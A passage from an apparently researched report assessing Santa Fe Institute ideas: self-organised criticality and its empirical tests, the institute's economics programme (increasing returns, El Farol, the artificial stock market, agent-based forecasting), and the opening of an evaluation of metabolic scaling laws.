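Horgan reported that some people considered self-organised criticality the leading candidate for a unified theory. The institute adopted the idea but did not originate it. Per Bak, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, published it in 1987 with Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, and he was on the Santa Fe faculty by 1995.

Manna, in *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality*, sets out the model. Imagine a square grid on a table, with a small number of sand grains on each square. Drop grains one at a time on random squares. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, and grains pushed over the edge fall off the table. A neighbour that now holds four topples in turn. No new grain falls until everything is still. Here is a single avalanche on a small grid, after a grain lands on the middle square, which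 already held three:

| | Before the grain lands | After the middle square topples | After the top middle square topples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 3 1 | 2 4 1 | 3 0 2 |
| Middle row | 1 3 2 | 2 0 3 | 2 1 3 |
| Bottom row | 0 2 3 | 0 3 3 | 0 3 3 |

That grain caused two topplings and pushed one grain off the table. If the next grain lands on the right-hand square of the middle row, it causes three topplings, and four grains fall off.

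On a large grid, the pile grows while it is low, because most grains stay where they land. Once enough sand has built up, avalanches reach the edge and carry grains away. The pile settles into a state where avalanches of every size occur, with no typical size, and their sizes follow a power law. The exponent is between 1.2 and 1.3 in computer estimates, so an avalanche ten times as large is about 16 to 20 times as rare. Physicists knew of such critical states in magnets, but a magnet reaches one only when somebody sets the temperature exactly right. Bak called the sandpile self-organised because it reaches its critical state without any such adjustment.

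This looked promising as a general theory because the statistics depend very little on what is toppling. Bak believed that earthquakes, stock-market fluctuations, extinctions and brain waves all showed the pattern, and he told Horgan that his theory could explain "something about everything". He expected it to help turn economics and psychology into hard sciences within years. Vice President Al Gore wrote that the theory had helped him understand changes in his own life.

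### Real sand and rice

Physicists soon tested the theory on real sand. At the University of Chicago, Heinrich Jaeger, Chu-heng Liu and Sidney Nagel slowly rotated a half-filled drum to tilt the surface of the sand, and used a capacitor to measure the grains that fell out. The theory predicted that avalanche sizes would follow a power law, but they found a peak at a characteristic size. The sand stayed still for a while and then slid in one large avalanche. Nagel said that Bak's model did not describe even a sandpile very well.

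Another group dropped grains slowly on the centre of a horizontal disc and weighed what fell off the rim. The avalanches followed the predicted pattern in small piles but not in large ones. *Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* describes a further experiment, which Vidar Frette and colleagues published in 1996, and quotes their conclusion that self-organised criticality "is not a universal phenomenon". Frette's group fed rice into a narrow gap between two glass plates, and found that long grains produced the power law but rounder grains did not.

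Bak replied that other sandpile experiments had confirmed the model, and the long-grained rice did too. But the rice result is a problem for a general theory, perhaps a bigger one than the failures with sand. The theory's main claim was that details hardly matter, and here the outcome depended on the shape of the grain. *Breakdown of Self-Organized Criticality* offers two modified computer models that behave like real sand, nearly critical when small and dominated by large avalanches when big. A theory that needs a modified model to cover sand gives little reason for confidence that it covers stock markets.

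### How many power laws survive a test?

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence for self-organised criticality came from graphs. Researchers counted earthquakes or cities by size, plotted the counts with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and looked for the straight line that a power law produces. But other distributions also look almost straight on such a plot, and fitting a line can give the wrong exponent even when the data do follow a power law. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and fitting a line to the histogram gave exponents between 1.2 and 1.5.

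Their replacement for the ruler has three steps. First they estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable, and they also estimate the size above which the law holds. Next they generate a thousand or more artificial data sets that follow the fitted law, and they rule out the power law if no more than one in ten of these fits as badly as the real data. Finally they check whether a rival curve fits just as well, usually the log-normal, which arises when many independent factors multiply together.

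They applied this to 24 data sets that people had claimed, or at least suspected, to follow power laws. Seven failed outright, including earthquakes, wildfires, personal wealth and links to web sites. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but that is weak praise, because small data sets pass easily and rival curves often did as well. Counting the team's own verdicts gives a more sober picture:

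| Verdict on the power law | Data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good fit, no convincing rival | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Good fit, but rivals fit too | 10 | City populations, wars, blackouts |
| Better if it bends at the largest sizes | 10 | Earthquakes, wildfires, solar flares |
| Not supported | 3 | Wealth, sizes of web downloads |

The bend doesn't refute Bak's theory, which predicts that the largest events will be rarer than a pure power law implies because any real fault or forest is finite. Earthquakes and fires could still be critical, though their size distributions no longer give much evidence of it. The one convincing power law, for words in a novel, doesn't support the theory either. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) consider word frequencies almost certainly irrelevant to it, although Bak discussed them in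 his popular book.

This was partly the institute's own work. Aaron Clauset was a researcher there, Mark Newman was a former fellow, and the institute helped fund the project. Like the re-run of Packard's experiment, the project shows that people close to the institute were willing to challenge its favourite ideas.

Watkins and his colleagues, several of whom had spent years working on self-organised criticality, tried to salvage a defensible version of the theory. They separated Bak's original claim, that some systems tune themselves to a critical point, from the bolder claims that grew up around it. Some readers took him to mean that this process causes all fractals (shapes that look similar at every magnification) or all power laws, and Watkins and his colleagues rejected both readings. The boldest claim, which Bak himself came to believe, is that self-organised criticality explains why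 history is unpredictable. Even for the original claim, they found unquestioned confirmation only in computer models. They added that some sandpile models produce power laws in avalanche size without any link between distant parts of the pile, so a power law alone does not show that the mechanism is present.

### What Horgan's article said

By the time Horgan's article appeared in June 1995, the Chicago experiment was six years old and the re-run of Packard's was two. Several of the sharpest critics he quoted were insiders. Jack Cowan, a Chicago mathematical biologist who shared only a surname with the institute's first president, had helped to found the institute and sat on its board. He liked some of the work but complained of "tremendous hype". He said that too many people saw that a simulation's output resembled something in nature and then treated the simulation as a model of it. He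 suggested that the institute's main discovery so far was how hard it is to do science on complex systems.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, who had taught Kauffman and pioneered the use of mathematics in the study of evolution, visited the institute twice for a week each time. He called artificial life "basically a fact-free science" and recalled that on his last visit he was the only person to mention a fact, which the others thought was in rather bad taste. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, a Nobel laureate in economics who had also worked in artificial intelligence, predicted that the idea of unification would fail.

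Philip Anderson's doubts matter most, because he had spoken at the founding workshops and was on the board. His 1972 essay *More Is Different* argued that each level of nature needs its own laws and concepts, so psychology is not just applied biology. Complexity scientists took this up as a slogan against reductionism. But the argument also counts against a general theory of complexity, as Anderson accepted, since laws that work for immune systems need not work for economies. He thought that some principles, such as those of thermodynamics, apply very widely, but that it was a mistake to expect a principle that works at one level to hold at every level.

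Horgan also pointed out that Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, had collected at least 31 definitions of complexity. One of them measures a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, which makes the random typing of monkeys more complex than *Finnegans Wake*. Horgan relied too on a paper in *Science* by Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who argued that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system because knowledge of the system is always incomplete. This argument proves less than he wanted, because it applies equally to weather forecasting, which is plainly useful. It makes more sense to ask how well a model predicts.

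His comparison of power laws with bell curves is better. Intelligence scores and the brightness of galaxies both follow bell curves, but hardly anyone concludes that they have a common cause. Bell curves do have a general explanation, which is that adding up many small independent influences tends to produce one, whatever the influences are. That theorem is among the most useful in statistics, but it explains almost nothing about intelligence or galaxies. A general theory of complexity might also have been correct and widely applicable but of little use to an ecologist. Crutchfield made a similar point when he told Horgan that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics.

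### The replies, and whether the article ended the search

Some people at the institute blamed the press. The economist Brian Arthur told Horgan that journalists had produced 90 percent of the exaggeration, then exclaimed that nobody knew what Darwin might have discovered with a computer. Mitchell conceded more in her later reply, in her 2009 book *Complexity: A Guided Tour*. She wrote that there were several sciences of complexity, not yet one. She thought the field might still lack the right concepts, as the study of heat did before the French engineer Sadi Carnot supplied some in the early nineteenth century. She may be right, but no present evidence could count against this hope about the future.

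Li Vigni gives the article a much larger role. He writes in *Complexity sciences* that the founders put their efforts into a general theory until the mid-1990s. He says that after Horgan's attack, the trustees and scientific advisers excluded some people and "officially abandoned" the search. He interviewed 170 people for his research and read the institute's bulletins, so the claim deserves some weight. But he cites no resolution or minutes in that passage, and he also says Horgan called the institute "fact-free", when Horgan was quoting Maynard Smith on artificial life.

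The order of events also makes it likely that Horgan's article hastened a retreat that had already begun inside the institute. Mitchell, who worked there, told Horgan before the article came out that she didn't know what a unified theory would even mean. George Cowan was already judging the institute by its community of scholars in 1994, and Holland admitted that year that he and his colleagues were still guessing. The article did have an effect, since the 1996 call for fellows favoured applicants who planned to collect data.

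The retreat was only partial. Li Vigni also reports that researchers turned to theories of particular phenomena that occur across several kinds of system, such as robustness, contagion, ageing and the growth of cities. The most ambitious of these, the scaling laws, used related mathematics to describe animals and cities. In recent years the institute has continued to describe its mission as understanding and unifying the patterns that physical, biological and social systems share. It still aimed to find common principles, but no longer expected a single theory to supply them all.

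### Where the ideas stand in 2025 and 2026

The edge of chaos survives mostly as a phrase, while self-organised criticality has an active research literature. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) reports that more than 10,000 publications have cited Bak's 1987 paper, and Watkins and his colleagues had counted about 6,600 a decade earlier. Mathematicians still work on the sandpile. *Symmetry Emergence in Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) relates curves from geometry to the patterns that appear in the sandpile as its grid becomes finer. Others still use the sandpile as a model, so it easily meets this report's standard for a durable result, though the credit belongs to Brookhaven.

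Interest has also moved to new subjects, including the brain. According to *Self-organized criticality as a fundamental property of neural systems*, enthusiasm for self-organized criticality faded after the 1990s and revived when Stefan Bornholdt and Thimo Rohlf found a simple way for a network to tune itself. Some neuroscientists now think the brain operates near a critical point, but others disagree.

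Specialists have become more careful about what counts as evidence of self-organized criticality. *New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) repeats the warning that a power law is necessary but not sufficient. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) calls for a mechanism that returns the system to the critical state whenever it strays. People who apply the theory to practical problems can be less cautious. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (2025), which concerns air traffic, calls the theory a "unified framework" for understanding catastrophes.

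Santa Fe still publishes on the subject. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) cites a chapter by the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud on self-organised criticality in economics and finance, which the institute's press published the same year. Some astrophysicists still pursue Bak's larger ambition. Thirty-eight years after the first sandpile model, *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* examines how one consistent theory could reconcile the sizes of events in astronomy, geology, biology and society.

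## Did the economics programme change economics?

Economics was the first field in which the Santa Fe Institute ran a long research programme, though no economists had attended the founding workshops. The push for the programme came from John Reed, the chief executive of Citicorp. In March 1986 the anthropologist Robert McCormick Adams, a trustee, told the board that he had met Reed. According to Fontana's *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics* (2009), Reed was annoyed that his economists had failed to predict the wave of bad debts in Latin America, and he was willing to pay for a new kind of economics.

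### The 1987 workshop

Reed's interest led to a ten-day meeting of ten economists and ten natural scientists in September 1987. Philip Anderson chose the scientists. Kenneth Arrow chose the economists, after George Cowan's first choice, James Tobin, had declined. Arrow was an unlikely person to lead a challenge to mainstream economics, because in the 1950s he had helped to establish general equilibrium theory, which looks for a set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market at once. By the 1980s many leading economists had added rational expectations, the assumption that people use all the information they have and make no systematic mistakes about the future. Arrow's guests included Thomas Sargent, one of the best-known advocates of that assumption.

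The physicists thought much of this was unbelievable. "And you guys really believe that?" Anderson asked. Arrow asked in return why physicists called a spin-glass problem solved when the system had not settled down. The economist Brian Arthur, who was there, recalls in *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics* (2018) that the meeting resolved no big issues but taught the physicists why economies are hard to understand. People react to one another, as neighbouring atoms in a magnet do, but they also guess what other people will do, knowing that those people are guessing too.

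Arrow wanted to keep the standard theory and use the scientists' tools where it failed, and he did not expect a new economics to result. Arthur, whom Fontana calls the only unorthodox economist at the workshop, had larger hopes. The institute asked him and John Holland to lead a permanent programme, but Holland could not get away from Michigan, so Arthur began alone in August 1988. When he asked for guidance, Reed's answer was that he could do anything he liked, provided it dealt with the foundations of economics and was not conventional.

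The brief was generous, but it moved away from Reed's complaint, since it didn't require anyone to predict a debt crisis. It also ruled out in advance the answer that conventional economics was mostly right. Arthur was later Citibank Professor at the institute, though the only influence he reports from the bank is this instruction to be different. After a year the group had no papers, and Arrow consoled Arthur by saying they had got further than the Cowles Foundation, a famous centre of mathematical economics, had in its first year.

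### Increasing returns and lock-in

Arthur arrived with his own subject, increasing returns. A product has increasing returns when it becomes cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. Most markets in economics textbooks show diminishing returns, meaning that a product gets harder to supply as its sales grow. On his website, *W. Brian Arthur*, he gives the example of Norway, where hydropower becomes expensive once the best dam sites are gone, so it shares the market with oil.

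Suppose two incompatible video formats, A and B, go on sale together. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer's favourite is worth 10 to them and the other format is worth 6. Either format is worth 1 more for every person who already owns it, because owners can swap films. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first everyone buys their favourite. But once A has five more owners than B, even a fan of B does better with A, because the extra owners add 5 to A's value and the fan prefers B by only 4. From then on everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

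Until one format's lead is large enough to decide the outcome, each sale moves the lead up or down by one, like a coin toss. The outcome is decided after 25 buyers on average, and each format wins half the time, so you could not predict the winner even if you knew everyone's tastes exactly. Economists call this path dependence, and they call the final state lock-in. The winner may also be the worse format. If B would have become worth 20 more to everyone after reaching 50 owners, but A pulled ahead when B had only ten, no single buyer has a reason to switch, although all of them would be better off switching together.

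Arthur was already working on problems like this when he met Arrow at Stanford in 1982, and he first heard of the Santa Fe Institute in April 1987. The institute gave the idea a larger audience. Mitchell Waldrop's popular 1992 book opens by portraying Arthur as an outsider whose profession would not listen to him, and *The New Yorker* told a similar story in January 1998.

The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Legend of Arthur* (1998), called that story "pure fiction". He wrote that economists had not resisted increasing returns, and that mainstream journals had published about 140 papers on the subject by 1987. His *An Increasing Returns Chronology* starts with work between 1975 and 1978 by Avinash Dixit, Joseph Stiglitz and others on competition under increasing returns. Krugman published his first paper on increasing returns in trade in November 1979, the month Arthur says he began to think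 about the subject. Arthur finished his first paper on it in 1983. Krugman considered Arthur's models basically similar to those of the game theorist Thomas Schelling in the 1970s, and thought they ignored the conceptual difficulties that had kept economists from using the idea more.

Several people replied in *Slate* to Krugman's article there. Collins (2022), in *The outsider to the narrow-minded profession*, reports that most of the letters defended Arthur and pointed out that he had always given credit to earlier writers. Arrow complained that Krugman was attacking a statement that neither Arthur nor the *New Yorker* article had made. Arrow (1994), in *Foreword by Kenneth J. Arrow to Arthur's book*, had already traced increasing returns back to Adam Smith and compared the tradition to an underground river that surfaces every few decades. He thought Arthur's contribution was to treat the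 process as a history in which chance matters, and he pointed to Arthur's work on Pólya processes. In the simplest of these, you draw a ball from an urn holding one red and one black, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls settles at a value that depends largely on chance in the early draws.

Krugman is right that others worked on increasing returns before Arthur, and that the idea entered mainstream economics through models of trade and growth that kept equilibrium and had nothing to do with Santa Fe. But those models mostly describe possible outcomes, whereas Arthur's describe how a market drifts into one of them. This was a real contribution, though a smaller one than Waldrop's readers would have thought.

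A separate dispute is whether markets often lock in to the worse product. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly inferior to a later layout by August Dvorak. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor and that its main support, a wartime US Navy study, was unreliable. A contributor to a 1995 exchange published by the Cato Institute replied that they had ignored the location of industries, where the case is much stronger. Carpet makers cluster in Dalton, Georgia, and costume jewellers in Providence, because of local accidents long ago. These clusters are good evidence that small events can have lasting effects, but weaker evidence that the effects are bad, since nobody knows whether carpets would be cheaper if the industry had grown up elsewhere.

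### The El Farol problem

Arthur's best-known work from his Santa Fe years concerns the difficulty that had impressed the physicists in 1987. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), he imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a Santa Fe bar with live music on Thursdays. The evening is enjoyable if at most 60 people come and unpleasant if more do. They cannot consult one another and know only how many came in earlier weeks.

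Under rational expectations, everybody would make the same correct forecast, but that is impossible here. If all 100 people expect 60 or fewer at the bar, they all go, and if they all expect more than 60, nobody goes. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, so people's forecasts have to differ, and there is no single best method of prediction to work out.

Arthur therefore simulated people who use rules of thumb. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random handful. Each week, everyone uses whichever of their own rules has been most accurate lately. If attendance over the last five weeks was 72, 48, 55, 66 and 63, for example, four simple rules would lead to these decisions:

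| Rule | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 63 | Stay at home |
| 100 minus last week's figure | 37 | Go |
| Average of the last four weeks | 58 | Go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 72 | Stay at home |

Attendance in the simulation kept fluctuating around an average of 60. Arthur's explanation is that an accurate rule attracts users, whose choices then make it inaccurate. If 70 people were using rules that predicted a crowd, only 30 would turn up. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, people would switch to them, and the bar would fill up again. On average, about 40 people expect a crowd and 60 don't, although the people in each group keep changing.

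Game theory can produce the same average attendance without any of this. If everyone goes with a probability of about 0.6, chosen at random each week, and a good night is as much better than staying home as a bad night is worse, nobody gains by behaving differently. Equilibrium theory therefore has an answer to the problem, but it takes for granted that people will reach it. El Farol shows that people with crude rules can get close to that answer without being told what it is.

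Physicists studied the problem longest. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, physicists at Fribourg in Switzerland, reduced it to what they called the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Players see only which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history, so with a memory of three rounds it has eight entries, and there are 256 possible strategies. Each player starts with a few randomly chosen strategies and plays the one that would have scored best so far.

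The result depends mainly on the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. When this ratio is small, many players end up with similar strategies and rush to the same side, and the group does worse than if everyone had tossed a coin. When the ratio is very large, the players do about as well as coin-tossers. In between they do better, and with two strategies each they do best at a ratio of about a third. For 101 players that means a memory of five rounds, which gives 32 histories. Later physicists solved a version of the game with the mathematics of spin glasses, which Anderson had offered as a bridge between fields in 1984. People still study the game, so it meets the standard for a durable result, but economists have learned little from it about particular markets, because nobody knows what memory length a real trader would have.

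### The artificial stock market

The programme's most ambitious project was a simulated stock market. Arthur says the first version ran on his own NeXT computer two or three years after the programme began, and that Arrow stared at its moving price chart for a long time. The simulated market was one of the earliest agent-based models in economics, meaning simulations in which many separate decision-makers follow rules and the researcher watches the overall outcome.

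Arthur, Holland and colleagues described the fullest version in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (1997). Twenty-five traders divide their money between a safe bond and a stock whose dividend varies at random. Each trader keeps 100 forecasting rules. A rule has a condition, such as "the price is above its recent average", and a formula for predicting next period's price and dividend when that condition holds. The conditions draw on twelve yes-or-no facts about the market, some comparing the price with the dividend (fundamentals) and others describing past price movements (technical analysis). Each trader relies on the most accurate rules whose conditions are met, and the computer sets the price so that total demand equals the number of shares.

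A genetic algorithm, a method Holland invented, periodically deleted a trader's 20 worst rules and bred replacements from the better ones. How often this happened determined what kind of market appeared. When the algorithm ran about once every 1,000 periods, the price stayed close to the value that rational-expectations theory predicts, and the traders agreed with one another. When it ran about once every 250 periods, the market had bubbles and crashes, heavier trading, and calm and turbulent spells like those in real markets. Traders also began to use technical rules. If enough traders believe that a rising price will keep rising, they buy, and their buying pushes the price up for a while.

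This result was attractive because the same traders could produce the textbook market or something more like Wall Street. But the designers set the learning speed by hand, and nobody could measure whether real investors revise their rules quickly or slowly in the model's terms, since its periods don't correspond to days or months. Blake LeBaron, who helped to build the market, acknowledged in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* (2002) that it had so many parts that it was hard to say which of them caused what, and that its builders had chosen the twelve facts themselves. The traders also had a fixed attitude to risk that made their demand for shares independent of their wealth. A trader who had lost money for years could move the price as much as one who had made a fortune, so the market could not show whether bad strategies die out.

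Norman Ehrentreich's *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined* (2002) identified a more damaging fault. The program's random changes to the rules added conditions more often than they removed them, so rules picked up references to past prices even when these didn't help. Running the genetic algorithm more often made more of these changes, which looked like a rise in technical trading. With the fault corrected, traders learned to ignore the twelve facts whether they learned quickly or slowly. The price series still differed between fast and slow learning, so the finding of two regimes partly held up, but the more exciting finding, the emergence of chartists, did not.

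The error lasted for years in a famous model whose builders included some of the most careful people in the field. An algebraic proof of similar importance would have been easier to check line by line. Economists who distrust simulation have a fair point, although the builders' openness about their methods allowed an outsider to find the mistake.

### Forecasts and central banks

Fontana counts the economics programme as ending in 2004. Its several directors led it in quite different ways, and by its second big workshop in 1996 its leaders no longer accepted Arrow's plan of merely adding to the standard theory. Arthur now regarded equilibrium economics as a special case. The economist Gerald Silverberg, reviewing the workshop's volume, supposed that the organisers had been wondering how to start a scientific revolution.

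If the programme revolutionised economics, the change was slow to reach policymakers. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks became more interested in models where banks and households differ and can harm one another financially. In a 2016 working paper, Bank of England staff and academics, including Doyne Farmer, a physicist who had attended the 1987 workshop, simulated the British housing market with first-time buyers, owners, renters and landlords. In the simulation, more buy-to-let landlords made house prices swing more, and limiting the share of very large mortgages made them swing less.

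The most important test for Reed's purposes is forecasting. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of Austria built from national accounts, business statistics and census data. The model's forecasts of output, inflation and other quantities were competitive with those of three conventional models. Two of these were statistical models that extrapolate from past values, and the third was a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the type that central banks use most, in which households and firms plan ahead and random shocks disturb the economy.

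This was an advance, because earlier agent-based models of whole economies had mostly imitated general features of the data and made no forecasts that could fail. But the results support no stronger word than "compete". Simple extrapolation is hard to beat in macroeconomics, DSGE models often don't beat it, and forecasts for Austria in ordinary years don't test the claim that agent-based models are better in a crisis. At the Bank of Canada, Cars Hommes and colleagues adapted the approach in *CANVAS* (2022), a model in which people learn simple forecasting rules, and its forecasts were also competitive with standard benchmarks. Researchers at the Bank of Italy have since released free software for running models of the Austrian kind, which should make it easier for sceptics to try them.

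The pandemic provided a harder test. In *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input–Output Model*, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) modelled how shortages spread between industries during the British lockdown, taking into account which supplies each industry could do without. In the spring of 2020 they published a forecast that British output would fall by about 21.5% in the second quarter, and the official figure was about 22%. Publishing a forecast before the event is rare in the field. But this was a single forecast of an unusual shock with a known cause, and the model tracked whole industries rather than individual people or firms.

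Nobody seems to have used an agent-based model to warn publicly of a debt crisis like the one that annoyed Reed. Central banks use the models for narrower jobs. *Agent-Based Modelling at Central Banks* (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed such work across policy institutions and concluded that the models had become effective complements to the banks' other tools. Most of the team worked at central banks and built such models, so they had some reason to be encouraging. Even so, they called the models complements, which is much closer to what Arrow expected in 1987 than to what Arthur expected in 1996.

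The journals give a similar impression. Robert Axtell and Farmer's *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (2025) takes up 91 pages of the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the American Economic Association's journal of surveys. This is solid recognition, but a survey explains a field to outsiders, and the handful of general journals that matter most for economists' careers still publish few agent-based models. The Austrian and Canadian models appeared in respected journals one tier below these. Arthur's El Farol paper appeared in the *American Economic Review*, but in its annual issue of short conference papers.

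### What mainstream economists accept and reject

Most economists now accept that markets can have several possible outcomes, that history may determine which one occurs, and that differences between people affect the whole economy. In *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2018), Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante showed that a cut in interest rates works largely through its effects on jobs and wages, since many households have little cash and spend what they earn. This resembles a Santa Fe conclusion, but the households in their heterogeneous agent New Keynesian (HANK) model still plan optimally and have rational expectations. The approach grew out of earlier equilibrium models with unequal households and drew little from the institute's work.

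The programme most clearly influenced economics through Sargent. With Ramon Marimon and Ellen McGrattan, he used Holland's learning programs in a 1990 paper on how a society of artificial traders might come to use one good as money. He then wrote *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* (1993), about people who learn as they go. Sargent mostly wanted to know when learners reach the rational-expectations answer, so he applied the Santa Fe tools to the question that Arthur hoped to leave behind.

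Most economists reject giving up optimisation and equilibrium as the starting point. One reason is Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model with fixed rules of thumb may fit the past and then fail when a central bank does something new. Another is that there is only one way to optimise a given goal but countless ways to fall short, so a modeller who can choose among them can produce almost any result. The artificial stock market, whose results depend on a learning speed set by hand, is a good example of this worry.

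Supporters reply that modellers can use surveys, experiments and transaction records to find out which rules people actually follow, and that equilibrium models also have plenty of adjustable parts. The first reply is stronger, but it depends on data that hardly existed in 1988. In *Introduction*, which opens the institute's fourth volume on the economy, Mealy, Bednar and colleagues stress that their field shares modern economics' growing emphasis on empirical work. One of the nine co-authors works at Poland's central bank.

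The strongest recent criticism of rational expectations has come from inside the mainstream. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2024), Moll, one of the economists behind HANK, argues that the assumption is absurd when people differ. To forecast next year's interest rate or wage, each household would have to forecast how income and wealth will be spread across the population. No real household does this, and the computation is extremely hard even for economists. Moll suggests several replacements, including learning from experience, but would still require supply to equal demand at every moment, given people's expectations. The Santa Fe stock market worked the same way. Its traders learned from experience and were often wrong about the future, while the computer found a price each period at which every share had an owner.

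## Do the scaling laws for animals and cities hold up?

The scaling laws are probably the best-known work to come out of the Santa Fe Institute since its leaders lowered their hopes for a general theory. A scaling law is a power law that relates a property of a system to its size, and its fixed power is called the scaling exponent. Unlike the power laws of Bak's sandpile, it compares whole systems of different sizes, for example by relating each animal's weight to its energy use.

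Geoffrey West, who was behind most of this work, kept the founders' ambition. West (2014), in *The Theory of Everything*, complained that physicists who use that phrase leave out animals, brains and cities. He called for a "Grand Unified Theory of Complexity" to go alongside theirs, though he expected it would always be incomplete.

### A physicist and two ecologists

West was working at Los Alamos when he began collaborating with the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist, of the University of New Mexico in Albuquerque. He later recalled that an administrator at the institute had introduced them. The ecologists had a biological puzzle that seemed to need West's training in physics. The institute issued the first paper by Brown, Enquist and West (1997) in its own series, and in April *Science* published it as *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology* (1997).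 Los Alamos and the university paid their salaries, so the institute got a famous result by providing little more than an introduction and a place to meet.

The puzzle concerned the basal metabolic rate, the rate at which a resting animal uses energy. An animal twice as long, wide and tall as another of the same shape has eight times the mass but only four times the skin area. If resting animals lose most of their heat through the skin, and have to produce as much as they lose, the larger one should use energy four times as fast. The metabolic rate *B* should therefore rise as *M*^(2/3), where *M* is body mass. According to *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling*, scientists proposed this surface law as early as 1839, and Max Rubner checked it in dogs in 1883.

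In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber plotted energy use against body mass for 13 species of mammals and got an exponent of about 0.74, which he and others later rounded to 3/4. Under Kleiber's rule, an animal with 16 times the mass uses 8 times the energy, because 16^(3/4) = 8. Under the surface law, which has an exponent of 2/3, it would use about 6.3 times the energy. The gap is small enough to be hard to measure. Even between a shrew and a whale a hundred million times heavier, the two rules differ by a factor of less than five.

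The exponent matters because simple geometry gives multiples of one third, so quarters need another explanation. Biologists repeatedly found quarter powers in other traits. West and Brown (2005), in a review of their theory, report that mammals' lifespans rise roughly as *M*^(1/4) and their heart rates fall as *M*^(−1/4). Large and small mammals therefore both get about 1.5 billion heartbeats in a lifetime.

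### The 1997 derivation

The theory explains the quarter-power exponents by the way blood reaches the tissues. The levels of the arterial network run from *k* = 0, the aorta, to *k* = *N*, the capillaries. Each vessel splits into *n* smaller ones, so level *k* has *n*ᵏ vessels, each with radius *r*ₖ and length *l*ₖ. The argument has four steps.

1. The network fills space. The vessels at each level must between them serve the whole body, and a vessel of length *l*ₖ serves a volume of roughly *l*ₖ³. So *n*ᵏ × *l*ₖ³ is the same at every level, which makes each vessel *n*^(−1/3) times as long as its parent.
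2. Total cross-section stays constant. The heart sends a pulse down the arteries, and part of it bounces back at a branching unless the smaller vessels match the larger one. Bouncing wastes energy, so natural selection should favour branchings without it. The *n* smaller vessels then have the same total cross-section as their parent, and each has *n*^(−1/2) times its radius.
3. Capillaries have the same size and the same blood flow in every mammal. The metabolic rate *B* is therefore proportional to the number of capillaries.
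4. Blood volume is proportional to body mass *M*. West and his colleagues derived this from the principle that the network wastes as little energy as possible, and measurements agree with it.

An example with *n* = 8 shows how these steps lead to 3/4. Each vessel is half as long as its parent, and the aorta holds about half of all the blood in the network, because each level holds half as much as the one before. Joining eight copies of this network to one new aorta makes a larger animal with eight times as many capillaries, so it uses eight times the energy. The new aorta has the cross-section of eight old ones and is twice as long, so it holds as much blood as 16 old aortas. The eight copies hold another 16 aortas' worth, since each holds two. The total rises from two aortas' worth to 32, so blood volume and body mass both increase 16 times while the metabolic rate increases eight times,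 and 16 to the power of 3/4 is eight.

Metabolic rate rises more slowly than body mass because blood in a larger body has further to travel, and it takes more blood to fill the longer vessels. The 4 in the exponent 3/4 comes from adding this extra length to the body's three dimensions. In *The Fourth Dimension of Life* (1999), West, Brown and Enquist tried to extend the argument to all organisms whose exchange surfaces fill space, including those without a heart.

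The second step holds only in large vessels. In small ones, friction damps the pulse, and less energy is lost if the total cross-section grows at each branching. This slows the blood, which gives oxygen time to pass into the tissue. A network made entirely of small vessels would give an exponent of 1, so the theory yields 3/4 only when the large vessels dominate.

### Is the exponent really three-quarters?

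In 2001 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went back to the data. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz, in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, found that the evidence for Kleiber's law was thinner than its reputation. Of the 67 mammals in one classic collection from 1945, 32 were not plain measurements. Most of those came from formulas that earlier researchers had fitted, and the rest from corrections for the animals' activity. The author of another influential collection had not fitted a line at all, but had drawn one with the slope that he thought others had established. Dodds and colleagues then calculated exponents for much larger collections:

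| Animals | Species | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Kleiber's mammals, 1932 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Mammals up to 10 kg | 357 | 0.67 |
| Mammals over 10 kg | 34 | 0.88 |
| Both groups of mammals together | 391 | 0.71 |
| Birds | 398 | 0.66 |

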